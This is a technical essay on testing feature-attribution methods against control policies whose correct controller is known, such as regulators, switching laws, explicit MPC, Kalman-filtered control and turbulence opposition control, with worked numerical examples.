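At (2, −1) the force is −1 and the gradient is zero, as it is everywhere off the curve. Integrated gradients from the zero state are also zero for both inputs. Along the straight line between the two states, the force is −1 everywhere except at the zero state, where the cart is at rest on the target and the force is 0. The force therefore changes only in a jump at the reference input, which integrating the gradient misses. Sundararajan and colleagues' completeness proof doesn't cover this case because it assumes a continuous function.

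The Shapley values, which do not depend on slopes, are (−1.5, +0.5). They match those for the clipped law at (4, −1) because the forces at the corners are again −1, +1 and −1. So a test that compared only these values couldn't distinguish a controller that switches from one that saturates.

An ordinary neural network is continuous, so it can only replace the jump with a steep slope. Integrated gradients then regain completeness, but the split depends on the network's behaviour very close to the target. If the network responds there to position alone, position receives −1 and velocity receives 0. If it responds to x₁ + x₂, they receive −2 and +1. Both networks could match the time-optimal law everywhere except in a tiny area around the target, and the cart would move almost identically under either. Moving the reference input away from the jump changes the comparison that the attributions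 explain. If the reference is a cart parked one metre to the right, the force is −1 at both the reference and the input being explained, and both integrated gradients and Shapley values assign zero to position and velocity.

Merrill and colleagues extended integrated gradients to models that jump, such as decision trees. Their method handles jumps whose boundary is perpendicular to an input's axis. *An exploration of the influence of path choice in game-theoretic attribution algorithms* (2020) explains that when a path crosses such a boundary for a single input, that input receives the entire jump. The cart's switching curve bends, so the method doesn't apply to the whole curve. At the target, though, the curve runs along the velocity axis and only position determines which side of it a state is on, so the same rule would suggest (−1, 0).

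Switching laws matter for tests because trained policies often resemble them. In *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?*, Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues (2021) examined policies for the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard set of control tasks with simulated robots and other mechanical systems. Bang-bang control uses only the extremes of the permitted range. The policies sampled actions from a Gaussian distribution, which allows any force in that range, but after training they consistently used the extremes, particularly on tasks with a spinning finger, a two-legged walker and a four-legged robot. When the task was to swing up a pole on a cart, the policy used extreme forces for the swing and near-zero forces to hold the pole upright.

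The researchers then allowed only the two extreme values for each action. These restricted policies generally performed about as well as the originals across four learning algorithms. To reduce the effect of differences in exploration, the researchers also trained restricted policies to imitate Gaussian policies that had already been trained. The imitators did well on every task shown except humanoid walking.

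The paper traces this behaviour to the reward. If the reward doesn't penalise actions and they enter the dynamics linearly, the quantity to be maximised at each moment is linear in the action, so its maximum lies at one end of the range. A penalty proportional to the size of the action adds zero as a third option. A quadratic penalty, like the regulator's, generally favours intermediate actions. The reward therefore determines which known controller applies, and a benchmark designer who removes the penalty on force replaces a regulator with a switching law. However, Seyde and colleagues found that on tasks with rare rewards, Gaussian policies trained with an action penalty stopped exploring and learned only to keep their actions small.

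A tester of a saturated policy must also decide whether to explain the action before or after clipping. In some programs, the network outputs an unlimited number and the simulator clips it. For the cart at (4, −1), integrated gradients give (−4, +1.732) for the network's output and (−1.764, +0.764) for the clipped force on the cart.

### A different gain in each region

Clipping the regulator is simple, but it isn't generally the best way to drive a cart with a weak motor. Suppose the cart is 8.66 metres to the right and moving left at 5 m/s. The unclipped regulator would apply no force at that moment and brake with a force of about 2 one second later. A motor limited to a force of 1 can't do that. Even if it braked fully from the start, the cart would need 12.5 metres to stop.

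Model predictive control (MPC) takes such limits into account. At every time step the controller predicts the next N steps, finds the cheapest sequence of actions that respects all the limits, applies the first action and starts again. For a linear system with quadratic costs and linear limits, one can solve this problem for all states in advance. At the best solution, some limits bind and others don't. If we know which ones bind, we can treat them as equations, and what remains is a problem much like the unconstrained regulator, with the solution

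u = −Kᵢx + gᵢ

The states at which the same limits bind form a flat-sided region i, and each region has its own gain Kᵢ and offset gᵢ. Explicit MPC computes these regions, gains and offsets in advance. Engineers use it when there is no time to solve an optimisation problem at every step. *An output-sensitive algorithm for multi-parametric LCPs with sufficient matrices* (2008) mentions power converters that need hundreds of thousands of decisions per second. It also computes the regions for a small system with a force limit of 1.

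Karg and Lucia (2018), in *Efficient Representation and Approximation of Model Predictive Control Laws via Deep Learning*, give an example with five regions. The system is an oscillator with two state variables, both of which must stay between −1 and 1. The controller looks one step ahead and pays for force but not for the next state. It therefore applies no force unless the next state would leave the permitted box, and then applies just enough to keep it inside. The central region has zero gain, and each of the other four corresponds to one side of the box. Where the upper limit on the second variable binds, their matrices imply

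u = 1.188 − x₁ − 0.642x₂

At x = (1, 0.4) the force is −0.068. The gradient, (−1, −0.642), recovers the region's known gain with the sign reversed. Gradient times input gives (−1, −0.257), which sums to about 18 times the actual force because it leaves out the offset. Integrated gradients from zero give (−0.054, −0.014), because only the last 5 per cent of the line from zero to x lies in the region. Shapley values give −0.034 to each input, because neither variable alone would push the next state out of the box. Beechey and colleagues use a similar equal split to introduce Shapley values. In a parliament where three parties hold 49, 49 and 2 of 100 seats, any two can pass a law, so each party's value is one third.

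Explicit MPC suits tests on neural networks because a network of rectified linear units can represent it exactly. The clipped cart needs only two such units. If z is the regulator's request, then

clip(z) = −1 + max(0, z + 1) − max(0, z − 1)

For more regions, Karg and Lucia use the fact that any continuous piecewise-linear function is the difference of two convex ones, each of which is the largest of several linear functions. A rectified unit can compute the larger of two numbers, since max(a, b) = a + max(0, b − a), and further layers can compare the result with the remaining functions one by one. Their theorem gives a sufficient width and depth. In their example, they trained the two parts on 1,000 random states each, rather than setting the weights by hand, and stopped when the largest error was below 0.001, which they considered exact.

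Braniff and Tian (2025), in *YANNs*, avoid training by copying the regions and gains directly into a network's weights. Units in the first layer output 0 or 1 depending on which side of each boundary the state lies. The next layer has one unit per region, which outputs 1 only if the state is on the correct side of all that region's boundaries, and the network then evaluates the matching linear law. *Exact representation and efficient approximations of linear model predictive control laws* (2024) uses units that clip their input at both ends, and reports that these networks usually need far fewer layers and units than rectified ones. The clipped cart needs only one such unit. For a given control law, gradients inside a region, integrated gradients and Shapley values should be the same on all these networks, but layer-wise relevance propagation may differ.

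Exact networks are practical only for small systems. Li and You (2026), in *ReLU Networks for Model Predictive Control*, note that the size of an exact network is tied to the number of regions, which typically grows exponentially, and that in practice people train networks to approximate the law. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Linear Quadratic Regulator Regions* (Fernandez, Togashi and colleagues, 2020) offers a compromise. During training, the biases are kept large enough that no rectified unit switches while the state is near the target, so the network is linear there. After training, the last layer is adjusted to match a regulator's gain. The purpose was to control a real pendulum safely, but a trained network with a known gain in one region would also suit a benchmark.

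Naagarajan, Wagner and Streif (2026), in *Hierarchical Causal Abduction*, object to attributing a predictive controller's actions to the current state at all. In their example, a greenhouse is at 22 °C and its limit is 25 °C, but the controller starts cooling because it predicts 28 °C three steps later. They explain the action by the binding limit and criticise common attribution methods for missing it. On the greenhouse, their method scored 0.478 for answer correctness, against 0.311 for LIME, which fits a simple model around the input.

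That comparison doesn't show that attributions to the state are wrong. The binding limit explains why the controller is in its current region, and the gain describes how the readings affect the action within it. If the weather forecast is an input, an attribution method can credit it too. The answer key came from human annotators, so the score measures agreement with their explanations rather than with a derivation from the control law.

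### Attribution over time

All these controllers receive the exact state. With a noisy sensor, a good controller also needs earlier readings. For a linear system with quadratic costs and Gaussian noise, the best controller uses a Kalman filter to keep a running estimate of the state, then multiplies that estimate by the regulator's gain. One can then calculate the exact weight of each past reading.

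The simplest example has one state variable, with every constant set to 1:

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + uₜ + wₜ and yₜ = xₜ + vₜ

Here y is the reading, w and v are independent noise with variance 1, and the cost per step is x² + u². The regulator's Riccati equation reduces to P² = P + 1, so P = 1.618 and the gain is K = P/(1 + P) = 0.618. The variance of the filter's prediction error satisfies the same equation, so the weight L that the filter gives to a new reading is also 0.618. Suppose the controller has to choose uₜ before the reading yₜ arrives. Its estimate x̂ then follows

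x̂ₜ₊₁ = x̂ₜ + uₜ + L(yₜ − x̂ₜ) = (1 − K − L)x̂ₜ + Lyₜ

where the second step uses uₜ = −Kx̂ₜ. The factor 1 − K − L is −0.236. Writing out the estimate in terms of past readings gives

uₜ = −0.382yₜ₋₁ + 0.090yₜ₋₂ − 0.021yₜ₋₃ + …

The alternating signs depend on the timing and the sensor noise. If the controller can use the current reading, the weights are −0.382, −0.056 and −0.008, all negative. With the one-step delay, the second weight is nearly zero when the sensor noise variance is 4 and −0.017 when it is 9. A tester who changes the simulator's noise therefore has to recompute the correct weights.

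The weights also depend on the policy's inputs. If a policy receives its own past actions together with past readings, as many do, the filter doesn't have to infer those actions from the readings, and the weight on yₜ₋₂ changes from +0.090 to −0.146. If yₜ₋₂ were one unit higher, it would add −0.146 to the present force as evidence that the state is too far to the right. But it would also have made the previous force more negative by 0.382, which would already have moved the state to the left, so the controller would add +0.236 to compensate. The weight on yₜ₋₂ includes both effects when readings are the only inputs, but the +0.236 is attributed to the previous force when past forces are inputs too.

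A third set of numbers measures causal effects in the closed loop. Each is the amount by which the present force would differ if a sensor error had raised a past reading by one unit, including the effect of that error through later states and readings.

| Question about the reading | One step old | Two steps old | Three steps old |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight, with readings as the only inputs | −0.382 | +0.090 | −0.021 |
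| Weight, with past forces as inputs too | −0.382 | −0.146 | −0.056 |
| Effect of a sensor error in the closed loop | −0.382 | +0.090 | +0.125 |

The error in the reading from three steps ago changed the next force by −0.382, which moved the state. The newest reading includes this shift, which adds +0.146 to the direct weight of −0.021. An attribution method that holds the recorded history fixed can't detect this effect, and a benchmark shouldn't require it to.

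A network that receives both readings and forces could use either formula, or a blend of the two, and control the system identically, because past readings determine past forces. Random exploration during training removes this freedom, because the applied force then contains information that the readings lack. A recurrent network carries its history in an internal memory, so attribution to the current inputs does not reach the earlier readings. To get a weight for each past reading, the tester has to trace the calculation back through the earlier steps and decide whether to hold past forces fixed.

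### Small decision problems

Some tasks have a limited number of states and actions, such as a robot that moves between the cells of a grid. Dynamic programming solves them exactly. It starts with a guess for the value of every state and repeatedly replaces each value with the best that a single action can achieve:

V(s) ← maxₐ [ r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ], summed over the possible next states s′

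where r(s, a) is the expected reward for action a in state s, and p is the probability of each next state. With a discount factor γ below 1, every sweep through the states shrinks the largest error at least by the factor γ. The actions that achieve the maximum are the optimal ones.

When more than one action is optimal, even the optimal policy is not unique. Suppose a robot starts at the bottom left of a three-by-three grid and receives a reward of 1 for reaching the top right. With γ = 0.9, moving right and moving up are both worth 0.729 at the start. One optimal policy moves right until the robot reaches the last column, then up. It uses only the column number, so the row is an inert input. Another moves up first and uses only the row number. The value function depends on both numbers under either policy.

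A small penalty for each upward move would break the tie. Discounting reduces the weight of later penalties, so the robot should move right first. Without the penalty, training can produce either policy or a mixture of the two, and the tester has to examine the trained network to find out which input should receive the credit.

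## Whether the trained policy follows the known controller

Unlike the robot on the grid, a regulator has only one optimal policy, but a network trained on the regulator's task may not have learned it. If it hasn't, a benchmark that scores attributions against −Kx counts the policy's departure from K as an error in the attribution method. How likely this is depends on whether the experimenter set the policy's weights by hand, fit them to examples of the known controller's actions, or trained the policy by reinforcement learning.

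### Weights set by hand and weights fitted to examples

A network of two rectified linear units computes the regulator's law exactly:

u = max(0, −Kx) − max(0, Kx)

At x = (2, −1), with the gain (1, 1.732) from the double integrator, the first unit outputs 0, the second outputs 0.268, and the force is −0.268. Task ground truth and network ground truth are the same at every state, including states the cart would never reach.

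This network can expose faults that a single-layer version can't. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) lists guided backpropagation among the common gradient methods. It works back through the network, setting negative gradients to zero. At (2, −1) the active unit has an output weight of −1, so the method returns zero for both readings. At the mirror-image state (−2, 1) the other unit is active, and the method returns the correct gradient, (−1, −1.732). The policy is equally sensitive at both states, so the zeros at (2, −1) are an error in the method.

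The two units also have a kink wherever Kx = 0, including at the target. Most software sets the slope of a rectified unit to zero at its kink, so the computed gradient is zero there. If a program approximates integrated gradients from the target in 50 steps and evaluates the slope at the start of each step, the first step adds nothing and every contribution is 2 per cent too small.

Setting the weights by hand gives the strongest guarantee that a network follows the known controller, but it also gives the least realistic network, because training rarely produces such orderly weights. Chen and Agazzi describe an intermediate design. Its first layer contains pairs of rectified units whose input weights point in opposite directions. These directions are chosen at random and then fixed, and training adjusts only the output weights. With as many pairs as state variables, the network can represent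 any linear control law.

In imitation, the experimenter chooses a set of states, computes −Kx at each, and trains an ordinary network to reproduce those forces. The network then has realistic weights, and the experimenter can measure its error at as many states as needed. But a small error in the force does not guarantee a small error in the attributions. Suppose the network has learned

u = −Kx + 0.001 · sin(1000(x₁/2 + x₂))

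The policy's force is the regulator's plus an extra term that is never larger than 0.001 in magnitude. At (2, −1) the extra term is zero, but its slopes are 0.5 for position and 1 for velocity, so the gradient changes from (−1, −1.732) to (−0.5, −0.732). The extra term has the same slopes all along the line from the zero state to (2, −1), so integrated gradients from the zero state change from (−2, +1.732) to (−1, +0.732). Shapley values and occlusion change by at most 0.002 because they compare outputs instead of slopes.

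A trained network is unlikely to ripple this fast, but anyone scoring gradients or integrated gradients on an imitator should check its slopes as well as its forces. The check also shows how much error the imitator itself could cause. If the slope for input i stays within δᵢ of −Kᵢ along the path, exact integrated gradients stay within δᵢ|xᵢ| of the reference attribution, so only a larger discrepancy counts against the method or its software.

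### Policies from reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is the most realistic source of test policies because most of the policies people want explained come from it, but it gives the least assurance that a policy follows the known controller. The existing theory mostly concerns policy gradient methods, which repeatedly adjust the policy's parameters in the direction that lowers the cost fastest.

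Cen and Chi (2023), in *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control*, present the central theorem, which Fazel and colleagues proved in 2018. The policy is u = −Kx, and the method searches over K. The cost C(K) is not convex, so the search could in principle settle at a gain that is worse than the optimal gain K*. The theorem excludes this with an inequality:

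C(K) − C(K*) ≤ c · ‖∇C(K)‖²

where c depends on the system. Wherever the gradient is zero, the right-hand side is zero, so the cost must be optimal. With a suitable step size, the excess cost shrinks by at least a constant factor at each step. The theorem requires a starting gain with finite cost, initial states that vary in every direction, and exact gradients.

Without a model of the system, an algorithm has to estimate the gradient from simulated runs. In *Sample Complexity of the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, Neshaei Moghaddam, Olshevsky and Gharesifard (2024) trace how many cost evaluations theory requires to bring the excess cost below ε. The number was of order 1/ε⁴ in the analysis by Fazel and colleagues and 1/ε² in later work. Neshaei Moghaddam and colleagues propose an algorithm that reduces it to 1/ε, ignoring logarithmic factors. Halving ε multiplies the number of evaluations by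 about 16, 4 or 2, respectively. The 1/ε guarantee requires a discount factor close enough to 1 and a starting gain that already stabilises the system, and it holds only with a fixed probability.

These results bound the cost, but attributions depend on the gain. If the cart's starting position and velocity are independent with equal variances, the gain (1.15, 2.05) gives a cost only 1 per cent higher than the optimal gain (1, 1.732). At position 2 and velocity −1, the two gains produce similar forces, −0.25 and −0.268, but the velocity contribution is 2.05 instead of 1.732, an 18 per cent difference. Near the optimum, the excess cost grows with the square of the gain error, so reducing the gain error by a factor of ten requires reducing the excess cost by a factor of a hundred.

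The theorem also doesn't extend to every policy class that contains the optimal law. Chen and Agazzi construct a counterexample in which the next state is simply the current action, so the best policy is to do nothing. Their policy has one parameter for a linear term and one for a fixed, jagged function, and it does nothing when both parameters are zero. They concentrate the starting states at two points. From there, an initial policy sends the system exactly to the tips of two narrow spikes in the function. Any small change to the parameters misses a tip and raises the cost, so the policy gradient method never leaves this poor policy.

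Chen and Agazzi avoid the problem by training first with a discount factor of zero and then raising it gradually. They prove that this reaches the optimum for policies that are linear in their parameters, including the design with random first-layer units. Their proof assumes exact gradients and infinitesimal steps, and they leave ordinary neural networks as an open problem.

Experiments on linear quadratic problems are less alarming than the counterexample, though the trained policies still fall short of the exact optimum. *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning* tested a method that perturbs the policy's weights at random and moves towards the perturbations that earn more reward. On a slightly unstable system with three state variables, the method found nearly optimal linear policies, but it needed orders of magnitude more data than estimating A and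 B and solving the Riccati equation. The paper conjectured that this system would be particularly hard for policy gradient methods, but did not test them.

The system's matrices imply an optimal gain of about (0.044, 0.013, 0.001) for the first of its three actions. The third entry is so small that a policy could have the wrong sign for it and still be nearly optimal. A benchmark that compares an attribution's signs with those of the optimal gain would then penalise a faithful attribution.

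Training can produce more varied policies on harder tasks. In the same paper, 100 training runs per task with different random seeds produced several distinct gaits in simulated humanoids. Some hopped on one leg, and others walked backwards or moved in a swirl.

### The discount belongs to the reference

Even perfect training only reaches the optimum of its own objective, and most reinforcement learning programs discount future costs. The reference attribution has to use the same discount. For a discrete-time regulator, Neshaei Moghaddam and colleagues give the optimal gain as

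K = γ(R + γBᵀPB)⁻¹BᵀPA

where P solves a Riccati equation that also contains γ. In the noisy-sensor example, which had one state variable and every constant equal to 1, K was 0.618 without discounting. With a discount, the equation for that system becomes P = 1 + γP/(1 + γP), and K = P − 1. At γ = 0.9, K is 0.588, so a benchmark that used the undiscounted gain would report an error of about 5 per cent for a perfect attribution of a perfectly trained policy.

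Discounting affects the cart more, even though the discount is milder. A factor of 0.99 per step is a common default, and at ten steps a second it reduces the continuous-time gain to about (0.917, 1.634). This is almost the same change as the one caused by holding each force for a tenth of a second, and the force at (2, −1) again falls by about a quarter. The effect also depends on the time step, because the same factor at a hundred steps a second discounts the future ten times as fast.

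The optimal controller for a discounted objective may not stabilise the system, as Chen and Agazzi note. Suppose the state doubles at every step without control, and B, Q and R are again 1. At γ = 0.2, the state still grows by 38 per cent a step under the optimal controller. A tester who saw this growth might reject a policy that had learned the optimal controller correctly.

Chen and Agazzi's paper, like Murray's notes, seems to misprint the optimal gain. Its formula has 2R in place of R, which conflicts with the paper's own formula for the cost gradient and gives a gain of 0.447 instead of 0.618 in the undiscounted example.

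### The same actions from different readings

A policy can match the known controller's actions throughout normal operation and still use its inputs differently. For the double integrator used earlier, raising the cost weight on velocity from 1 to 4.25 changes the gain given by the Riccati equation to K = (1, 2.5).

Under this controller, the cart's motion is a sum of two parts. One decays as e^(−2t) and the other as e^(−t/2). The fast part soon disappears, and in what remains the velocity is always minus half the position:

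x₂ = −0.5x₁

A cart that starts at rest two metres from the target is still 0.97 metres away after two seconds, but its velocity is already within 0.02 m/s of the line.

On this slow line, the optimal force is −x₁ − 2.5x₂ = −x₁ + 1.25x₁ = 0.25x₁. A policy that ignores velocity and computes u = 0.25x₁ gives the optimal force there, and so does a policy that ignores position and computes u = −0.5x₂. If the cart starts on the line and nothing disturbs it, both policies produce the same run and the same return as the optimal controller.

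A linear network would learn the fourth policy in the table from records of the optimal controller on the slow line, if gradient descent started from zero weights. This policy has the smallest weights of all the linear policies that fit those records. The table gives contributions at (2, −1), with the zero state as reference input. The last column gives the cart's position ten seconds after a push at that state adds 0.1 m/s to its velocity.

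| Policy | Position | Velocity | Force | Position after the push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −x₁ − 2.5x₂ (optimal) | −2 | +2.5 | +0.5 | 0.01 m |
| 0.25x₁ | +0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | 14.9 m |
| −0.5x₂ | 0 | +0.5 | +0.5 | 0.2 m |
| 0.2x₁ − 0.1x₂ | +0.4 | +0.1 | +0.5 | 6.1 m |

A faithful attribution gives all the credit to the one reading the policy uses, whether that is position or velocity. The known controller's reference attribution is (−2, +2.5), so a benchmark that used it would mark the faithful attributions for both single-reading policies as errors, and one of them would appear to have the wrong sign for position. Comparing forces or returns along normal runs wouldn't reveal the problem. A version of Shapley values that estimates missing readings from the present ones wouldn't reveal it either, because on the slow line it gives each reading half the credit under all four policies.

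The push separates the policies because it takes the cart off the slow line. The optimal controller brings it back. The velocity-only policy stops the cart in the wrong place. The position-only policy pushes the cart away from the target. This is harmless on the slow line, where the cart moves towards the target fast enough, but off the line the remaining error grows exponentially.

An imitator is most at risk if it learns from records of a plant in steady operation. Some records from off the line would identify the gain in principle, but training might take a long time to learn it from them. If the states spread a hundred times as far along the line as across it, plain gradient descent on a linear policy corrects errors across the line 10,000 times more slowly. Reinforcement learning is at less risk because its random exploration keeps disturbing the cart, and the position-only policy then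 performs badly. The theorem by Fazel and colleagues requires initial states to vary in every direction, so starting every run on the slow line would violate its conditions. Agents have learned similar but less exact shortcuts in the video games Pong and CoinRun.

### Checking the policy away from its usual path

The remedy is to test the policy at states it seldom visits. If the policy is known to be linear, the forces at two states in different directions from the target determine both entries of the gain. A neural network may have a different gain in each region, so the tester needs many starting states, spread over the whole range in which the attribution method will evaluate the network. That range can be wider than in normal operation. For example, to compute Shapley values at (2, −1) with a zero reference, the software evaluates the policy at (2, 0) and (0, −1), which are both off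 the slow line.

A tester can check the closed loop directly by pushing the cart, or adding an error to a sensor, and comparing the response with the known controller's. The direction of the push matters because the tester learns nothing from a push that keeps the cart on the slow line. A system with hundreds of state variables has too many directions to try them all, and on a real machine some of the most informative pushes may be dangerous.

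The most direct check compares the trained policy's Jacobian with the regulator's. A policy's Jacobian is the matrix of slopes of every action with respect to every input, and the regulator's is −K at every state. The tester can estimate the trained policy's Jacobian without the attribution software by changing each input slightly in turn and recording the change in force. In a ReLU network, the Jacobian is constant within each linear region, so one estimate covers the whole region, but a large network may have far too many regions to measure.

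This check largely determines some of the later scores. If the policy's Jacobian matches −K and the software works, the gradient method will score nearly perfectly against the gain. If the match holds along the path from the reference input, integrated gradients will also be right. A strict check also removes the noticeably nonlinear networks, so the test becomes less useful for choosing between methods as the reference attribution becomes more certain.

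Some policies' weights cannot be determined from their behaviour on the system. If the cart has two identical position sensors, their readings match for every starting state and push, so the network can divide the weight between them in any way without changing its behaviour. The tester can determine the weights by feeding the network two conflicting readings. But the known controller does not give a unique reference for them, because every division of the weight is optimal.

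### Controllers that are known but not optimal

Engineers often have a control law that works well without being the best possible. Opposition control is an example from fluid mechanics. Turbulent flow along a wall causes drag, and the controller blows or sucks air through the wall to counteract the motion above it. Beneitez, Cremades and colleagues (2025), in *Improving turbulence control through explainable deep learning*, write it as

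v_wall = −v′

where v′ is the fluctuation in the flow's velocity away from the wall, measured a short distance above it. The controller doesn't use u′, the fluctuation along the wall, so u′ is an inert input. With a reference input of zero, the reference attribution is −v′ for v′ and 0 for u′.

In *Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning Reveals Energy-Efficient Control Strategies for Turbulent Drag Reduction*, Tonti and Vinuesa (2026) compared opposition control with four learned policies that received both u′ and v′. They trained the policies in a small simulated channel and tested all five controllers in a larger one from 50 new starting conditions. Opposition control cut drag by 23 per cent and the learned policies by 32 to 34 per cent.

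Such a policy can't be computing −v′ at every state, since it would then perform like opposition control. It may well use u′, and an attribution that gives u′ substantial credit may be correct. The learned policies also change the flow differently from opposition control. Without control, bursts of fast fluid towards the wall, called sweeps, account for 54 per cent of the fluctuations at the sensors. Their share is 49 per cent under opposition control and between 2 and 11 per cent under the learned policies.

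A policy that departs from the known controller can perform worse than it. Beneitez and colleagues trained one policy to weaken streaks, which are long regions of fast or slow flow near the wall. After subtracting the power that the control consumed, the policy saved 18 per cent, while opposition control saved 22.7 per cent. An attribution that disagrees with opposition control is no evidence that the policy is better or worse, or that the attribution is wrong.

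The learned policies may not be optimal either. Of the four in the 2026 comparison, the one with a reward based directly on wall friction cut drag less than the three with rewards based on Shapley values. Beneitez and colleagues found the same pattern and suggest that it arises because each agent sees only part of the flow and because the other reward guides training better. Training on the friction reward may therefore not have found the best policy for that reward, though the change from a small channel to a large one complicates that conclusion.

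The Shapley values in these studies explain flow predictors, not the policies. Tonti and Vinuesa trained separate networks to predict the flow's velocity, the skin friction or the pressure at the wall a short time ahead. They used SHAP, a family of methods for approximating Shapley values, to measure how much each part of the flow contributed to those predictions. Another network learned to produce the resulting maps quickly, and the controller earned more reward when the values in the maps were smaller. Even an accurate map may not show how the policy weighs u′ against v′.

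Tonti and Vinuesa describe the most efficient policy's behaviour as consistent with "pressure-gated actuation", because it acts mainly where the pressure at the wall is close to normal. But the policy doesn't receive pressure as an input, so no attribution to its inputs can assign importance to pressure. The pattern must come from how the policy responds to u′ and v′.

Opposition control can still be used in a test if the experimenter writes it into a network or trains a network to imitate it. The known controller has to be optimal only if the policy is trained by reinforcement learning, which would not otherwise lead the policy to it. A network trained to imitate opposition control would still need checks like those for the slow line, because it could use u′ as a partial substitute for v′. In the uncontrolled flow, u′ and v′ have opposite signs in 84 per cent of the fluctuations at the sensors.

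### Pitfalls from graph networks

Graph neural network researchers ran into many of these problems earlier. These networks take graphs as input, such as a molecule with atoms as nodes and bonds as links. To test attribution methods, researchers plant a known pattern in random graphs and check whether the method finds it. In *When Comparing to Ground Truth Is Wrong* (2021), Faber and colleagues argued that these tests can fail for reasons unrelated to the method. Chaszczewicz summarises the pitfalls, and each has a counterpart in control.

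A network trained to distinguish motif A from motif B can output A unless it detects B, so an attribution that doesn't highlight A can be correct. Similarly, a controller can learn a constant force instead of using a sensor. Suppose a cart is on a slope that pulls it to the right with force s, and a tilt sensor reports s. The known controller is −Kx − s. If s is 0.5 in every training run, the network can learn the constant −0.5 and ignore the sensor. The sensor's reference attribution, relative to level ground (s = 0), is then −0.5, but its faithful attribution is zero. Varying the slope during training prevents this mismatch.

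Redundant evidence makes attributions hard to check when part of a motif is enough for the right answer. *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (Himmelhuber, Joblin and colleagues, 2021) examines a standard data set that attaches 80 five-node "houses" to a random graph. The network has to predict which part of a house a node belongs to, and the reference attribution is the whole house. For nodes where the roof meets the walls, either the roof triangle or the square below it led to the right answer about as reliably as the whole house. A method that returns only the triangle may therefore describe the network correctly even though it doesn't match the reference.

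In control, the slow line is an extreme case of redundant evidence, because either reading is enough. Faber and colleagues add that redundancy can mislead tests that remove an input and watch the output. If either of two motifs is sufficient, removing one changes nothing, so each looks unimportant. A controller that acts on the median of three position sensors has the same problem. While the three agree, replacing any one reading with zero leaves the median unchanged, so occlusion gives each sensor an attribution of zero.

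Two remedies for redundancy apply only partly to control. Himmelhuber and colleagues propose finding the motif that the trained network depends on and using it as the reference. For a controller, this would mean replacing −K with the policy's measured slopes. That handles a policy that has departed from the known controller, but it makes the known controller unnecessary and favours attribution methods that work like the measurement. Agarwal, Queen and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating explainability for graph neural networks*, allow several valid references, compare the attribution with each, and keep the best score. On the slow line, that rule would accept (−2, +2.5), (+0.5, 0) and (0, +0.5) for any of the policies, although only one describes the network under test.

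An explanation is trivial if it matches the reference without using the network. In graphs, naming a node's nearest neighbours sometimes works. For the cart with gain (1, 1.732), reversing the sign of each reading gives (−2, +1) at the state (2, −1), where the reference is (−2, +1.732). This rule always gets both signs right. If all directions from the target are equally common, it also ranks the two readings correctly in five states out of six. A method that does not use the policy could therefore score highly on a benchmark that tested only signs and ranks on this cart.

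A poorly trained network may not use the motif at all, so a method that fails to find it has made no mistake. Agarwal and colleagues point out that this can happen even if the task has only one correct explanation. Low accuracy is a useful warning of this in graph networks, but the return is a weaker warning for controllers, because the gain (1.15, 2.05) gave a return only 1 per cent worse than the optimum and the policies on the slow line matched the optimum. A benchmark should therefore report how far the policy's Jacobian is from −K, as well as its return.

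Finally, a network's architecture can force it to process information that the reference leaves out. Many policies receive the last two positions instead of position and velocity, and have to work out the velocity from the difference. With readings a tenth of a second apart, and the gain (1, 1.732) as before, the cart's control law becomes

u = −pₜ − 1.732 · (pₜ − pₜ₋₁)/0.1 = −18.32pₜ + 17.32pₜ₋₁

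If the cart was at 2.1 metres and is now at 2 metres, the force is still −0.268, but the contributions, measured from zero, are −36.64 for the current position and +36.37 for the previous one. A tester who expected −2 and +1.732 would think a correct attribution was wrong by a factor of about 20.

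## Correlated inputs and inputs used only to cancel noise

The contributions of −36.64 and +36.37 in the last example are so large because the calculation combines readings that never occur together. Setting the previous position to zero while keeping the current one at 2 metres implies that the cart moved 2 metres in a tenth of a second. The software could instead replace the previous position with a value that fits the current one. This choice matters whenever inputs are correlated, and a closed loop often correlates them.

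If carts start at random positions with unrelated random velocities and nothing pushes them, position and velocity become positively correlated, because carts moving right tend to end up on the right. A controller reverses the sign of this correlation. When the regulator with gain (1, 1.732) drives the double integrator to the target from rest at random positions on both sides, the correlation over complete runs is −0.87. With gain (1, 2.5) it is −0.93, so the correlation depends on the policy as well as on the type of run.

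### Two ways to leave an input out

The interventional, or marginal, version of Shapley values draws the absent inputs independently of the present ones, as the earlier calculation with background data did. The conditional version draws them only from cases where the present inputs have their current values. According to Sarpong and Commey, interventional values measure how forcing an input to its reference value would change the output, and conditional values measure how observing the input changes the expected output.

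For a linear law with zero-mean inputs, the interventional values are the familiar −Kᵢxᵢ. The conditional values take a little more work. Let u = −k₁x₁ − k₂x₂, and let both inputs be Gaussian with mean zero, variance one and correlation r. If we know only x₁, the expected value of x₂ is r·x₁, and the reverse holds if we know only x₂. The expected force is then

- 0 with neither reading
- −(k₁ + r·k₂)x₁ with position alone
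- −(k₂ + r·k₁)x₂ with velocity alone
- −k₁x₁ − k₂x₂ with both

Position's Shapley value is the average of what it adds when it arrives first and what it adds when it arrives second:

φ₁ = ½[−(k₁ + r·k₂)x₁] + ½[−k₁x₁ − k₂x₂ + (k₂ + r·k₁)x₂] = −k₁x₁ + (r/2)(k₁x₂ − k₂x₁)

By symmetry, φ₂ = −k₂x₂ + (r/2)(k₂x₁ − k₁x₂). The correction terms cancel in the sum, so the values still add up to the force.

With K = (1, √3), x = (2, −1) and r = −0.8, the conditional values are about (−0.21, −0.05), while the interventional values are (−2, +1.73). Someone who knows only that the cart is two metres to the right expects it to be moving left at 1.6 m/s and the regulator to be braking with a force of +0.77. Someone who knows only the velocity expects a force of +0.93. The actual force is −0.27 because the cart is moving more slowly than expected from its position and is farther away than expected from its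 velocity. Each reading raises the expected force when it is learned first and lowers it when it is learned second, and the two effects nearly cancel.

Real runs rarely have equal variances, but the formula still applies if one divides each reading by its standard deviation and multiplies its gain by the same number. In the runs from rest described above, velocity's standard deviation is half of position's. If we treat those data as Gaussian, the conditional values at (2, −1) are (−0.38, +0.12), so velocity's sign is positive again. A tester who used r = −0.8 and unit variances as an approximation would record the wrong sign for velocity in the answer key.

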